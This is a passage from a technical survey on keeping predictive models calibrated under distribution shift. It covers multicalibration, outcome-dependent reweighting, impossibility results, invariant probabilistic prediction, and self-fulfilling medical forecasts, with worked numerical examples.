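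Their main theorem uses a weaker condition, often called multiaccuracy, which limits the error across all forecasts together rather than at each forecast separately: |E[h(X)(Y − f(X))]| ≤ α. This guarantees that the average forecast is right in the target, but forecasts that are too high can cancel out forecasts that are too low. Calibration at every forecast requires the stronger condition above, which they cover in a supplement.

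To build the predictor, an algorithm searches for a weight function under which the current forecasts are biased, corrects that bias and repeats. Deng and colleagues prove that this process ends. Each correction of a bias larger than α lowers a loss, such as the squared error, by at least an amount proportional to α², and the loss can't fall forever.

*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) proves that multicalibration itself carries over to the target, with an extra error that depends on how far the true density ratio is from the nearest one in the family. It also notes that every nonnegative weight function in the family describes a target that the guarantee covers. But the guarantee divides the tolerance by the average weight, so it is weak for rare groups. With a tolerance of 0.001, the average forecast for a group that makes up 1% of the source can be off by up to 0.1.

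Kim and colleagues tested their method on two US health surveys with about 20,000 adults each. In the source survey, 27.7% of people died within 15 years, compared with 17.6% in the target survey, partly because the source had many more people over 75. The source rate therefore overestimates the target rate by 10.1 percentage points. Importance weighting reduced the error to 2.4 points, a random forest to 1.1, and the same forest after multicalibration to 0.5. Multicalibration also reduced the forest's error in 11 of 12 demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, of whom only 2.2% died, the error fell from 6.0 points to 1.8. The exception was people aged 75 and over, for whom it rose from 0.5 to 2.2. A forest trained on weighted data had a slightly smaller overall error (0.35 points), but it must be retrained for each target.

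A second experiment, on voting in the 2014 US midterm elections, used increasingly strong artificial shifts. The version that searched for biases with decision trees had low error when a decision tree had also generated the shift, but considerable error when a logistic model had. The family used in the search therefore has to fit the shift that occurs. Both experiments measured average outcomes, so they don't show whether individual forecasts were calibrated in the target.

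### Weights that depend on the outcome

A weight that depends only on the inputs can't describe a change in P(Y | X). In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore let the weights depend on the outcome too. The condition becomes

E[h(X, Y)(Y − p) | f(X) = p] = 0,

and the weight for a target is P_target(x, y) / P_source(x, y). The calculation for covariate shift still works, now without any assumption about P(Y | X).

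For a yes-or-no outcome and a calibrated predictor, the left side equals

p(1 − p) × (average h among cases with the outcome − average h among cases without it),

with both averages taken over the cases that get forecast p. A calibrated predictor therefore withstands a shift exactly when, at each forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the shift makes cases with the outcome and cases without it more common by the same factor on average.

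The technicians' marks on X-rays are an example. At the first hospital, 80% of X-rays from patients with cancer and 10% of the others have a mark. At the second, 30% of each group do. The weight for a marked X-ray is therefore 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for patients with cancer and 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 for those without. A model that assigns marked patients a risk of 0.67, their true risk at the first hospital, fails the test. A constant forecast of 0.2, the share of patients with cancer at both hospitals, passes because the average weight is 1 both among patients with cancer and among those without.

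A multicalibrated predictor always exists when the weights depend only on X, because the true risk in the source, P(Y = 1 | X = x), passes the test for every such weight. Once the weights depend on Y, the true risk can fail the test, and sometimes no predictor passes.

Wu and colleagues prove that a predictor is multicalibrated for the weights of a set of environments exactly when it is invariant across them, meaning that no function applied to its forecasts would lower the squared error in any of the environments. Wald and colleagues had linked exact invariance to calibration in each training environment. Wu and colleagues' result also covers approximate invariance, and targets from which nobody has collected data. If the average squared violation of multicalibration is at most α for each weight, remapping the forecasts can lower the squared error in any covered target by at most 2√α, which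 is 0.02 for α = 0.0001. The converse also holds approximately, but its bound weakens as the smallest environment's share of the data shrinks.

### Mixtures and what lies beyond them

If a predictor passes the test for two weight functions, it passes for any linear combination of them, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The weight functions for which it passes therefore form a linear space. Wu and colleagues show that for a calibrated predictor, the density ratios of all the environments where it is calibrated span this space.

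A predictor calibrated in two hospitals is therefore also calibrated in any mixture of their patients. The same holds if some of the mixture's weights are negative, as long as the resulting probabilities aren't. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the environments differ only in how often the colour agrees with the label (90% and 80% in training, 10% in the test). Eight times the 80% distribution minus seven times the 90% distribution gives the test distribution, since 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1, so every predictor calibrated in both training environments is also calibrated in the test environment.

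The same multiplication applies to calibration errors. The model trained on the pooled data has an error of about 0.043 in each training environment, in opposite directions. Multiplying the sizes of these errors by 8 and 7 and adding the results gives the model's error of 0.64 in the test environment. A predictor that is only nearly calibrated in the training environments is reasonably safe in mixtures of them, but may not be safe far outside that range.

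The guarantee does not cover environments outside the linear space. If new handwriting made the digit agree with the label only 60% of the time instead of 75%, the digit model's forecast of 0.75 would be wrong, even though the model is calibrated for every frequency of matching colours. Environments can also lie outside the space even when they resemble the ones inside it. In the earlier example of three hospitals with normally distributed inputs, a model was perfectly calibrated in the first two hospitals and failed in the third. Sharing a type of distribution with the first two doesn't make the third a linear combination of them.

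Changes in prevalence are outside the space for any imperfect predictor. They correspond to the weight h(x, y) = y, which keeps the cases with the outcome and removes the rest. Wu and colleagues show that adding this weight to a family that already requires ordinary calibration leaves no predictor at all when outcomes are noisy. Ordinary calibration gives E[Y | f(X) = p] = p, and the new weight gives

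E[Y² | f(X) = p] = p × E[Y | f(X) = p] = p².

The variance of Y among cases with the same forecast is therefore p² − p² = 0, so the forecast has to determine the outcome completely.

Using a weaker weight doesn't help. Suppose the family contains 1 + 0.1y, which makes cases with the outcome 10% more common relative to the others. Subtracting the constant weight 1 leaves 0.1y, so the linear space still contains y. But a small shift causes only a small error in practice. Among cases with a forecast of 0.5, the true frequency rises to 0.55 / 1.05, or about 0.52.

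### The price of a larger family

A larger family of shifts leaves fewer predictors to choose from, and when the weights depend on the outcome, those that remain are usually less sharp. In the first hospital, the model that uses the technicians' marks correctly has a Brier score of 0.09, while a constant forecast of 0.2 scores 0.16. In the second hospital, the model scores 0.24 and the constant forecast still scores 0.16.

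Wu and colleagues give an example in which a numerical outcome Y equals a cause X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus noise. If both noise terms have variance 1, the best predictor is the average of X₁ and X₂, with a squared error of 0.5. It fails the test for the weight y − x₂, which describes changes in the noise of X₂. Using X₁ alone as the predictor passes the test, but its squared error is 1.

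They also describe the trade-off in general. A predictor that gives the true average outcome for a chosen set of features withstands any change in the remaining inputs, as long as the joint distribution of the features and the outcome stays the same. Adding features makes the predictor sharper but leaves fewer inputs free to change. A predictor that uses all the inputs has none of this protection. With no features, the predictor is a constant forecast, which withstands every shift that leaves the prevalence unchanged.

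When the weights depend only on inputs, no such conflict arises in principle, because the true risk passes every test. Wu and colleagues prove that under covariate shift, a predictor that is multicalibrated for a rich enough family has nearly the lowest possible squared error in every target. But to guarantee a squared error within 0.03 of the best for a predictor with ten forecast levels, their theorem requires an average squared violation below 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. No realistic dataset could confirm a violation that small, so the theorem is more useful for showing which weights matter than for certifying a model. In simulations, Ye and Li found that checking more groups and more forecast levels improved calibration but could slightly raise the squared error, particularly when the checks split the data into many small cells.

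### Training with pseudolabels

Wu and colleagues also propose a training method, MC-Pseudolabel. It starts with an ordinary trained model and repeats three steps:

1. Sort the training cases by the model's current forecast.
2. At each forecast level, fit the outcomes with a linear combination of the weight functions, and use the fitted values as new labels.
3. Retrain the model on these labels.

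The method estimates the weights by training a classifier to predict a case's environment from both its inputs and its outcome. The new labels are less strongly related to the spurious inputs than the original outcomes are, so the retrained model relies on those inputs less. When the fitted values stop improving on the model's forecasts, the model is approximately multicalibrated on the training data. Wu and colleagues prove that the method converges only for normally distributed data.

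Wu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with numerical outcomes. The first was to predict the incomes of Californians in the military from data on people in science, protective services and education. The correlation between income and weekly working hours was 0.38 to 0.59 in the training occupations but −0.30 in the military. The second was to estimate poverty from satellite images in new countries, and the third was to predict a ship's power consumption in new weather and at a later time. The ship data had no labelled environments, so the method gave more weight to cases that a simple model predicted badly. The table shows the results when they chose the settings without using target data.

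| Task and measure | Ordinary training | CLOvE | MC-Pseudolabel | Model trained on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, error | 0.487 | 0.455 | 0.428 | 0.332 |
| Poverty, correlation (worse of urban and rural areas) | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Ship power, error in megawatts | 1.92 | – | 1.61 | 1.18 |

On the income task, MC-Pseudolabel closed 38% of the gap between ordinary training and training on target data. The gain on the poverty task is well within the standard error of 0.06. For the ships, the best rival methods had an error of 1.69, and their difference from MC-Pseudolabel is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.2. Errors on the training distribution predicted errors in the target much better for MC-Pseudolabel (R² = 0.96) than for ordinary training (0.50), which makes it easier to choose settings. As with CLOvE, these results measure the accuracy of predictions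 in the new environment but not their calibration.

### Why unlabelled data can't replace assumptions

These guarantees all depend on choosing the right family of shifts in advance. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a more convenient approach, correcting the forecasts using unlabelled cases from the target, can't work without further assumptions.

Suppose every case in two targets, A and B, has the same input and the same original forecast. A quarter of the cases in A have the outcome, and three quarters of those in B do. A procedure that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data receives the same information for both targets, so it must return the same new forecast q. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in A and |q − 3/4| in B. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more.

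The same argument works for rates other than 1/4 and 3/4. With rates of 0 and 1, it gives an error of at least 1/2, and a forecast of 0.5 never does worse. Labels quickly distinguish A from B. With rates of 1/4 and 3/4, the majority outcome among 11 labelled target cases identifies the right target about 97% of the time.

The hospital with a new scanner is a less artificial example. Half of the patients have a shadow on their scan, which could be because illness has become more common or because the scanner produces more false shadows. The right probability of illness for patients with a shadow is 0.8 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so any single forecast is wrong by at least 0.24 in one of them.

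Knowing the prevalence in the target is enough for calibration but not for telling cases apart. In another construction by Afrin and Shihab, a model forecasts 1/4 and 3/4 equally often and is calibrated in the source. One target is identical to the source. In the other, the outcome occurs in three quarters of the cases given 1/4 and one quarter of those given 3/4. The prevalence is 1/2 in both targets, but the model's calibration error is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second. A constant forecast of 1/2 would be calibrated in both, but it would not distinguish between cases.

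An assumption helps by ruling out one of the indistinguishable targets. If P(Y | X) is the same everywhere and the input also occurs in the source, the source data show which rate is right. If only the prevalence has changed and the forecasts carry some information about the outcome, the mix of forecasts in the target reveals the new prevalence.

Older theorems reach a similar conclusion about classification errors. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, also consider a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Afrin and Shihab place no restriction on how the outcome depends on the inputs in the target. Ben David and colleagues instead grant the learner some common assumptions and show that these can still be too weak. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists the three that they examine:

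- Covariate shift: P(Y | X) is the same in source and target.
- Similar inputs: no two classifiers in the learner's class disagree much more often in one environment than in the other.
- A good shared classifier: some classifier in the class has a low error in both environments.

The second and third assumptions together are sufficient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why with a bound on the target error whose three terms are the source error, the difference between the two input distributions, and the error of the best shared classifier. Neither assumption can be dropped, even if covariate shift holds.

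Covariate shift assumes that P(Y | X) is the same in the source and target, but this guarantees less than it seems to because the two may have no inputs in common. Suppose all source cases lie at even positions on a fine grid and have the outcome, while all target cases lie at odd positions and don't. P(Y | X) is technically the same, since no position occurs in both environments. Classifiers that split the line at a threshold can hardly distinguish the two sets of inputs, but a learner trained on the source would predict the outcome for every case and be wrong about every target case. The calibration theorem for causal inputs excludes this example by requiring that every target input can also occur in the source.

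Classification error and calibration are different measures, so neither impossibility result replaces the other. In one recent response, which *From Approximation to Emergence* calls testable learning with distribution shift, the learner can reject the target sample instead of making predictions. This can help when the target's inputs look unusual, but it can't separate targets A and B, because a learner that receives the same data for both has to accept both or reject both.

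## Predicting a whole distribution under interventions

Most outcomes so far have been yes or no. If the outcome is a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in intensive care, a model has to predict how widely it could vary as well as give a best guess. A complete forecast is a probability distribution, which gives a probability for every statement of the form "the stay will last at most z days". The forecast is calibrated if, among patients who get the same forecast, these probabilities match the observed frequencies. A weaker check is whether, over all patients, 90% of stays fall inside the model's 90% intervals.

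Henzi, Shen and colleagues (2023) mention in *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction* that forecasts of intensive-care stays lost accuracy over time as treatments and hospital organization changed. In their model, environments differ through interventions on the inputs X, which can set X to a fixed value, shift it or transform it in some other way. The equation that produces the outcome Y stays the same. They want a model to learn to forecast Y with the interventional distribution, which is the distribution Y has when someone sets X to x from outside.

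### Constant error when the noise is additive

Suppose Y = μ(X) + ε, where the noise ε averages zero. A model that predicts the causal mean μ(X) has error ε. Intervening on X doesn't change how ε is distributed, so the average squared error is Var(ε) in every environment. This is true even if a hidden variable influences both X and ε, because the error depends only on ε.

Any other function h does worse under some intervention. If someone sets X to x, the expected squared error of h is Var(ε) + (μ(x) − h(x))², which exceeds Var(ε) wherever h differs from μ. The causal mean therefore has the lowest worst-case error. Henzi and colleagues prove the same result for some other kinds of point prediction, such as quantiles with their usual loss.

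The argument fails when the noise level depends on X, so that Y = μ(X) + σ(X)ε. If ε has a variance of 1, the squared error at x is σ(x)². Suppose the length of stay has a standard deviation of 1 day for routine patients and 2 days for complicated ones. The causal mean then has a squared error of 1 in a hospital that treats only routine patients and 4 in one that treats only complicated ones, although it is the best possible guess in both.

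Scoring rules for whole distributions have the same problem. For a numerical outcome, the log score is −log of the forecast's density at the observed value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the Brier score of every statement "Y is at most z" and adds these up over all z:

CRPS(F, Y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{Y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that Y is at most z, and 1{Y ≤ z} is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise.

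Doubling the spread halves the density at corresponding points, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log score. The CRPS doubles, because the gap between F and the step function at the observed outcome extends over twice the distance. The table gives the average scores of a correct normal forecast. The last row is a rescaled CRPS that Henzi and colleagues also use.

| Score | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | Change |
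|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the mean | 1 | 4 | × 4 |
| Log score | 1.42 | 2.11 | + 0.69 |
| CRPS | 0.56 | 1.13 | × 2 |
| Scaled CRPS | 1.06 | 1.41 | + 0.35 |

### Why no scoring rule stays constant

A different scoring rule can't avoid this. Henzi and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem with three assumptions:

- The noise ε is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.
- μ depends on one input and σ on another, and they can take every possible mean and every positive spread.
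- Interventions can set the two inputs to any values.

Under these assumptions, no strictly proper scoring rule gives the interventional distribution the same average score under every intervention. (A rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution reaches the lowest average score.)

Suppose, for contradiction, that some rule gives a constant average score c. By setting the inputs, you can give Y any normal distribution, and the interventional distribution is then the correct forecast. Every normal distribution, used as a forecast, would therefore score c on average when it is true. Because the rule is strictly proper, the same forecast would score more than c on average whenever a different normal distribution is true.

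Now let V = Z + Z′, where Z and Z′ are independent standard normal variables, and write N(a, b) for a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. V has the distribution N(0, 2), so the forecast N(0, 2) must score c on average. But given Z, V has the distribution N(Z, 1), so the forecast N(0, 2) is wrong for every value of Z. Its average score must then be more than c for each Z, and so more than c overall, which is a contradiction.

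Someone who knows Z can give a narrower forecast that is still correct, and a strictly proper rule must score that forecast better on average. Under the log score, where lower is better, the narrower forecast averages 1.42 and the wider one 1.77. With additive noise the spread never changes, so N(0, 2) and N(Z, 1) can't both be interventional distributions, and the proof doesn't apply.

The theorem rules out a constant score, but a forecast can still be calibrated. When an intervention sets X to x, Y follows the interventional distribution by definition, so a forecast that gives this distribution is exactly right. Its score is worse under some interventions only because Y is harder to predict under them.

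Equal scores can even be a sign of miscalibration. Suppose one hospital has only the routine patients and another only the complicated ones. A forecast with the correct spreads has log scores of 1.42 at the first hospital and 2.11 at the second. You could raise the first hospital's score to 2.11 by reporting a standard deviation of about 3.1 days there instead of the true value of 1 day, but its 90% intervals would then contain practically every stay.

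A constant score is still useful when the forecast is the interventional distribution. No other forecast has a lower score when someone sets X directly, so if the interventional distribution's score is the same under all interventions, none can have a lower worst-case score.

### A hidden confounder

Let X be the dose of a drug and Y the length of hospital stay, both measured as differences from a typical value, with Y = X + ε. Sicker patients get higher doses and would stay longer whatever the dose, so X and ε are positively correlated. They are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5.

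If a patient in the source data has a dose of 2, the expected value of ε is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and its variance is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so the correct forecast is N(3, 0.75). If researchers instead give the patient a dose of 2 regardless of illness, the dose carries no information about ε and the correct forecast is N(2, 1). A model that sees only the dose and always gives the same forecast for it can't be right in both cases.

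The table compares two fixed forecasts in four environments. The source forecast, N(1.5x, 0.75), is the correct distribution in the source environment. The causal forecast, N(x, 1), is the interventional distribution. In the second environment, doctors follow the same policy but double every dose.

| Environment | Correct forecast at x = 2 | Log score, source forecast | Log score, causal forecast | 90% interval coverage, source forecast | 90% interval coverage, causal forecast |
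|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | N(3, 0.75) | 1.28 | 1.42 | 90% | 90% |
| All doses doubled | N(2.5, 0.75) | 1.44 | 1.42 | 85% | 90% |
| Random doses, standard deviation 1 | N(2, 1) | 1.61 | 1.42 | 80% | 90% |
| Random doses, standard deviation 2 | N(2, 1) | 2.11 | 1.42 | 69% | 90% |

The causal forecast has a constant log score here because its spread is constant. Its coverage would be right even if the spread varied. Henzi and colleagues prove that 90% intervals from the interventional distribution contain the outcome 90% of the time under every intervention on the inputs, with or without hidden confounding, as long as the noise is continuous. This is because Y falls inside the interval exactly when ε falls between two of its own quantiles, and interventions on X don't affect how often that happens.

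This coverage is an average over all patients, so it is weaker than calibration. In the source, the causal forecast's 90% interval contains 94% of stays for patients with a typical dose (x = 0), but only 77% for patients with a dose of 2. The source forecast is better for predicting how long a particular patient in the source hospital will stay. The causal forecast is safer if the dosing policy might change in an unknown way.

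### Changes that keep the score constant

The impossibility theorem allows every intervention, but most models are exposed to only some of them. Under the log score, the average score of the interventional distribution is a constant plus the average of the log spread, log σ(X), so it stays the same under any intervention that leaves that average unchanged. The same condition keeps the average scaled CRPS constant.

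Suppose the standard deviation is 2 days for every patient in one hospital, while in another it is 1 day for half the patients and 4 days for the other half. The average log spread is the same in both hospitals, so the log score is too. Without confounding, the ordinary CRPS is 25% higher in the second hospital because the average spread is 2.5 days instead of 2, and the squared error rises from 4 to 8.5. With confounding, the CRPS also depends on how X and ε are related, because σ(X) multiplies the score instead of adding to it. Henzi and colleagues prefer the log score and the scaled CRPS because that relation is usually unknown.

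In a common model, the log spread is a weighted sum of the inputs. The log score then stays constant as long as the average of that sum does. The inputs' variances and correlations can change without affecting the score, and their averages can shift if the effects cancel out. But a hospital that starts admitting more complicated patients would usually break this condition, because its average log spread would rise.

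### Invariant probabilistic prediction

Henzi and colleagues turn this into a training method, invariant probabilistic prediction (IPP). It needs data from several environments with different interventions on the inputs. If R_e(θ) is the average score in environment e of a model with parameters θ, IPP aims to

minimize Σₑ ωₑ R_e(θ) + λ × (variance of the scores R_e(θ) across environments),

where the weights ωₑ add up to 1. The first term favours accurate forecasts and the second favours equal scores. An earlier method called V-REx uses the same objective with equal weights.

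Suppose, in the dose example, that five hospitals dose patients as in the source, while a sixth gives sicker patients lower doses, so that the covariance there is −0.5. The model forecasts N(bX, 1) and must learn b, whose causal value is 1. The average log score in the sixth hospital is higher than in the others by b − 1, so the scores are equal only when b = 1. With equal weights and no penalty, the method learns b = 1.33, because five of the six hospitals have the same confounding. The penalty lowers this to 1.14 with λ = 5 and to 1.06 with λ = 15.

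Henzi and colleagues choose λ by increasing it until the environments' scores no longer differ significantly in a statistical test. They prove that the estimated parameters converge to the right ones as the amount of data in every environment grows, provided that λ grows slowly enough and that exactly one set of parameters has the lowest constant score. For the normal model in which the log spread is a weighted sum of the inputs, they give several conditions under which there is only one such set. One is that there is no hidden confounding. Another is that there are more environments than inputs, and that the confounding varies enough between environments and points in an opposing direction in one of them, as in the sixth hospital.

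Henzi and colleagues' simulation has five inputs, hidden confounding and six environments with 100 to 1,000 cases each. Without a penalty, the estimated effects of the inputs on the mean were biased. The bias shrank as λ increased, but too large a penalty made the estimates worse again. The rule for choosing λ often picked a value that gave a small error. They then tested the forecasts under changes in the inputs' variances, correlations and averages. IPP had a lower maximum error over these changes than training without a penalty. But training without a penalty was clearly better when the test data had the same distribution as the pooled training data.

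The simulation's conditions favoured the method. All the test interventions kept the average log spread constant, as the theory requires. The sixth training environment nearly reversed the inputs, which made the confounding much easier to detect than it would be across six similar hospitals.

The single-cell experiment is a harder test. It involved predicting the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data had 11,485 undisturbed cells and nine environments of 101 to 552 cells each, in which biologists had disturbed one of the nine input genes. Biologists had also disturbed other genes, which gave more than 400 new environments, and Henzi and colleagues tested on the 50 where the ten genes' activity differed most from the training data. These disturbances could also affect the predicted gene by routes other than the nine inputs, which would violate the theory's assumptions.

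IPP had the smallest errors and the least variation between the test environments, and its advantage was largest in the worst environments. With a suitable penalty, its 90% intervals contained close to 90% of the outcomes on average. Their worst coverage in any environment was better than that of distributional anchor regression, an earlier method for robust forecasts, and of two conformal methods, which build intervals from a model's past errors. The conformal methods used only the undisturbed cells, so the comparison with them is not quite fair. When Henzi and colleagues added training data in which the outcome gene itself had been disturbed directly, stronger penalties made IPP's forecasts worse. This is expected because equal scores are not a sensible goal when the outcome's own equation changes.

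### Using the inputs of the new environment

IPP looks for one forecast to use everywhere. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, instead try to find the correct forecast for one particular target, using its inputs but none of its outcomes. With a single input, their model is

Y = βX + K(X − m) + noise,

where m is the average of X in the environment, β is the causal effect and K is the part of the slope that comes from the hidden confounder. In the source of the dose example, β is 1 and K is 0.5.

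If m is 0, the data determine only the total slope of 1.5, not how it divides between β and K. If the average dose in the source is instead 1, the regression line becomes Y = 1.5X − 0.5. The intercept must equal −K × 1, so K is 0.5 and β is 1. This works only because the causal equation has no constant term. With an unknown constant, the intercept from a single environment would not be enough to separate that constant from the effect of K. With several inputs, the method needs several environments whose average inputs point in enough different directions.

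For the target, García Meixide and Ríos Insua assume that the covariance between X and ε stays the same. K is this covariance divided by the variance of X, and that variance can be estimated from the unlabelled target inputs. If the target doses average 2 and have a variance of 4, K falls to 0.5 / 4 = 0.125, and the forecast for a dose of 4 is N(4.25, 0.94). This forecast is correct if the extra variation in doses is unrelated to illness.

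But if doctors double every value of X, the doses also average 2 with a variance of 4, and the correct forecast is N(4.5, 0.75). If the doses are random with the same average and variance, the correct forecast is N(4, 1). The unlabelled inputs look identical in all three cases, so the choice of forecast comes from the assumption about how the doses were set rather than from the target data, as in the impossibility results of Afrin and Shihab.

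García Meixide and Ríos Insua give β and K prior distributions and compute a posterior for the missing outcomes. When m is close to 0, the data provide little information about how to divide the slope, so the answer depends increasingly on the priors, which they chose mostly for technical convenience. An earlier, non-Bayesian version of the method becomes numerically unstable in that situation, while the Bayesian version stays stable. In their simulations, with four sample sizes and three numbers of inputs, the Bayesian version's intervals had close to the intended coverage. Its worst result was about as good as the best result from ordinary least squares.

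### Environments from a single dataset

IPP needs training data from more than one environment. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) creates artificial environments by reweighting a single dataset. The method uses the fact that, with additive noise, the causal mean has the same average squared error at every predicted value.

For a candidate function g, they take all the cases with a prediction of at most s and compare their average squared error with the average for the whole dataset. Keeping only those cases is a way of reweighting the data, so it creates a synthetic environment. They repeat this for every threshold s and combine the differences into a penalty:

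T(g) = average over s of (E[(Y − g(X))² 1{g(X) ≤ s}] − E[(Y − g(X))²] × P(g(X) ≤ s))²,

where s follows the distribution of the predictions themselves. The method minimizes the squared error plus λT(g). Yang and colleagues prove that this is the same as minimizing the worst-case squared error over reweightings that depend on the predicted value, with a cost for large reweightings. The guarantee therefore covers only covariate shifts.

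In one simulation, an outcome had one cause and one effect, and the relation between the outcome and its effect changed after training. Ordinary least squares had a squared error of 2.86 on data like the training data but between 8.9 and 13.9 after the changes. With a large penalty, the error was about 4.0 in every case, the same as for the true causal function. This was 40% higher than the least squares error when nothing changed.

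The method can't recover the causal function in the dose example. The source prediction, 1.5X, has a squared error of 0.75 at every predicted value, so its penalty is zero. The causal prediction, X, has a squared error of 1, so the method selects 1.5X however large λ is. Yang and colleagues point out that the same problem arises whenever the inputs and outcome are jointly normal and the least-squares prediction differs from the causal one, which is why they used other distributions in the simulation. To guarantee that the method recovers the causal function, they assume that no prediction with constant squared error is correlated with the noise, but this assumption can't be tested with a single dataset.

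It is also a problem if the spread of outcomes varies with the predicted value. If patients with longer predicted stays also have more variable stays, the causal mean has a larger squared error at higher predictions, so the method penalizes it. The method also gives only a single best guess, not a distribution.

Yang and colleagues tested it on single-cell data with 11,485 undisturbed cells and 50 new test environments. The table shows the squared error in the worst test environment for different numbers of training environments with a disturbed gene. DRIG is an earlier method that penalizes extra error in environments with a disturbed gene.

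| Environments with a disturbed gene | Least squares | DRIG | Synthetic environments | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Synthetic environments helped most when there were few real ones. With five or more real environments, DRIG alone did better. But Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the test environments, which nobody could do before deployment. With no disturbed genes in the training data, the largest λ they tried was the best in every run. They don't yet have a rule for choosing λ from the training data alone.

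## When acting on the predictions changes the outcome

In the cases so far, the environment changed for reasons unrelated to the model. But people use forecasts to make decisions, and those decisions can change the outcome. When they do, deploying a model creates a new environment, even if the same kinds of patients keep coming to the same hospital.

Suppose a model predicts heart attacks. It gives half of the patients a risk of 0.3 and the other half 0.1, and both numbers are right if nobody is treated. Once the hospital uses the model, doctors treat everyone with a forecast above 0.2, which halves their risk. Now only 15% of the patients given 0.3 have a heart attack, so the model looks badly miscalibrated. Its AUC also falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups have become more alike. The model looks worse because its forecasts were self-defeating. They led doctors to give treatment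 that cut the overall rate of heart attacks from 20% to 12.5%.

The inputs X are distributed as before, but P(Y | X) is different, so this is a conditional shift. Using only causes of the outcome as inputs doesn't prevent it, because deployment adds a new path to the causal graph:

X → forecast → treatment → outcome

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of venovenous ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO uses a lot of resources and often causes complications, so a hospital might refuse it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model might put patients who have had a stem-cell transplant in that group.

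Suppose that 5% of these patients survive without the machine and 25% would survive with it. If the model forecasts 5%, they don't get the machine, 5% of them survive, and the model is perfectly calibrated. A forecast of 25% would also be calibrated, because they would then get the machine and 25% would survive. A calibration check therefore can't show which forecast is better, although five times as many patients survive under the second. If the model keeps forecasting 5%, the check also won't reveal improvements in the machine, because nobody in this group receives it.

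*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that some prophecies change only how an outcome comes about. For example, a patient who would have died anyway may die after doctors withdraw treatment. Such cases are hard to learn from because a hospital's records may not show whether the treatment would have helped.

### When a higher AUC is a bad sign

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can do harm without losing discrimination. In their main example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and it keeps treating only the patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours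 respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is treating the wrong patients.

For example, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without. When the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the fast-growing group, overall six-month survival falls from 50% to 40%, while the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

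The formal results cover a simple setting. The model has one yes-or-no input, the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and it now treats patients whose forecast is above a threshold. Treatment therefore changes for only one of the two groups. The AUC rises if this pushes the groups' outcomes further apart and falls if it brings them closer together. If you know which policy the hospital had before, you can work out whether the change did harm:

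| The model predicts | Policy before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

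In simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for checking a model that a hospital has already deployed without proper testing, but they don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

### Calibrated before and after deployment

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have detected the problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. But a model can pass this check without helping anyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each group of patients, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

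The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues starts from the change in risk for patients with input x, which is

(new treatment − old treatment) × (risk with treatment − risk without treatment),

where "treatment" is 1 if the policy treats these patients and 0 if it doesn't. There are only two kinds of patients and they get different forecasts, so a calibrated model is also pointwise correct. If it's calibrated both times, each group's risk equals the same forecast both times. The change in risk is therefore zero, which means that one of the two factors is zero.

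With more kinds of patients, several kinds can share a forecast, and the treatment might help some of them and harm others by the same amount. But if the mix of patients is the same before and after deployment, the model still can't have changed the total number of heart attacks. The same mix gives the same average forecast, and calibration makes that average equal to the outcome rate in both periods.

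van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model isn't useful for treatment decisions. This goes slightly too far, because a treatment can matter in ways that the predicted outcome doesn't capture. If the hospital had stopped treating slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have stayed calibrated, but half of the patients would have avoided the side effects.

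The theorem also compares the new policy only with the one that produced the original data. If the hospital already refused ECMO to transplant patients before it had a model, the 5% forecast is calibrated both before and after deployment. The model doesn't make things worse, but it helps keep a bad policy in place.

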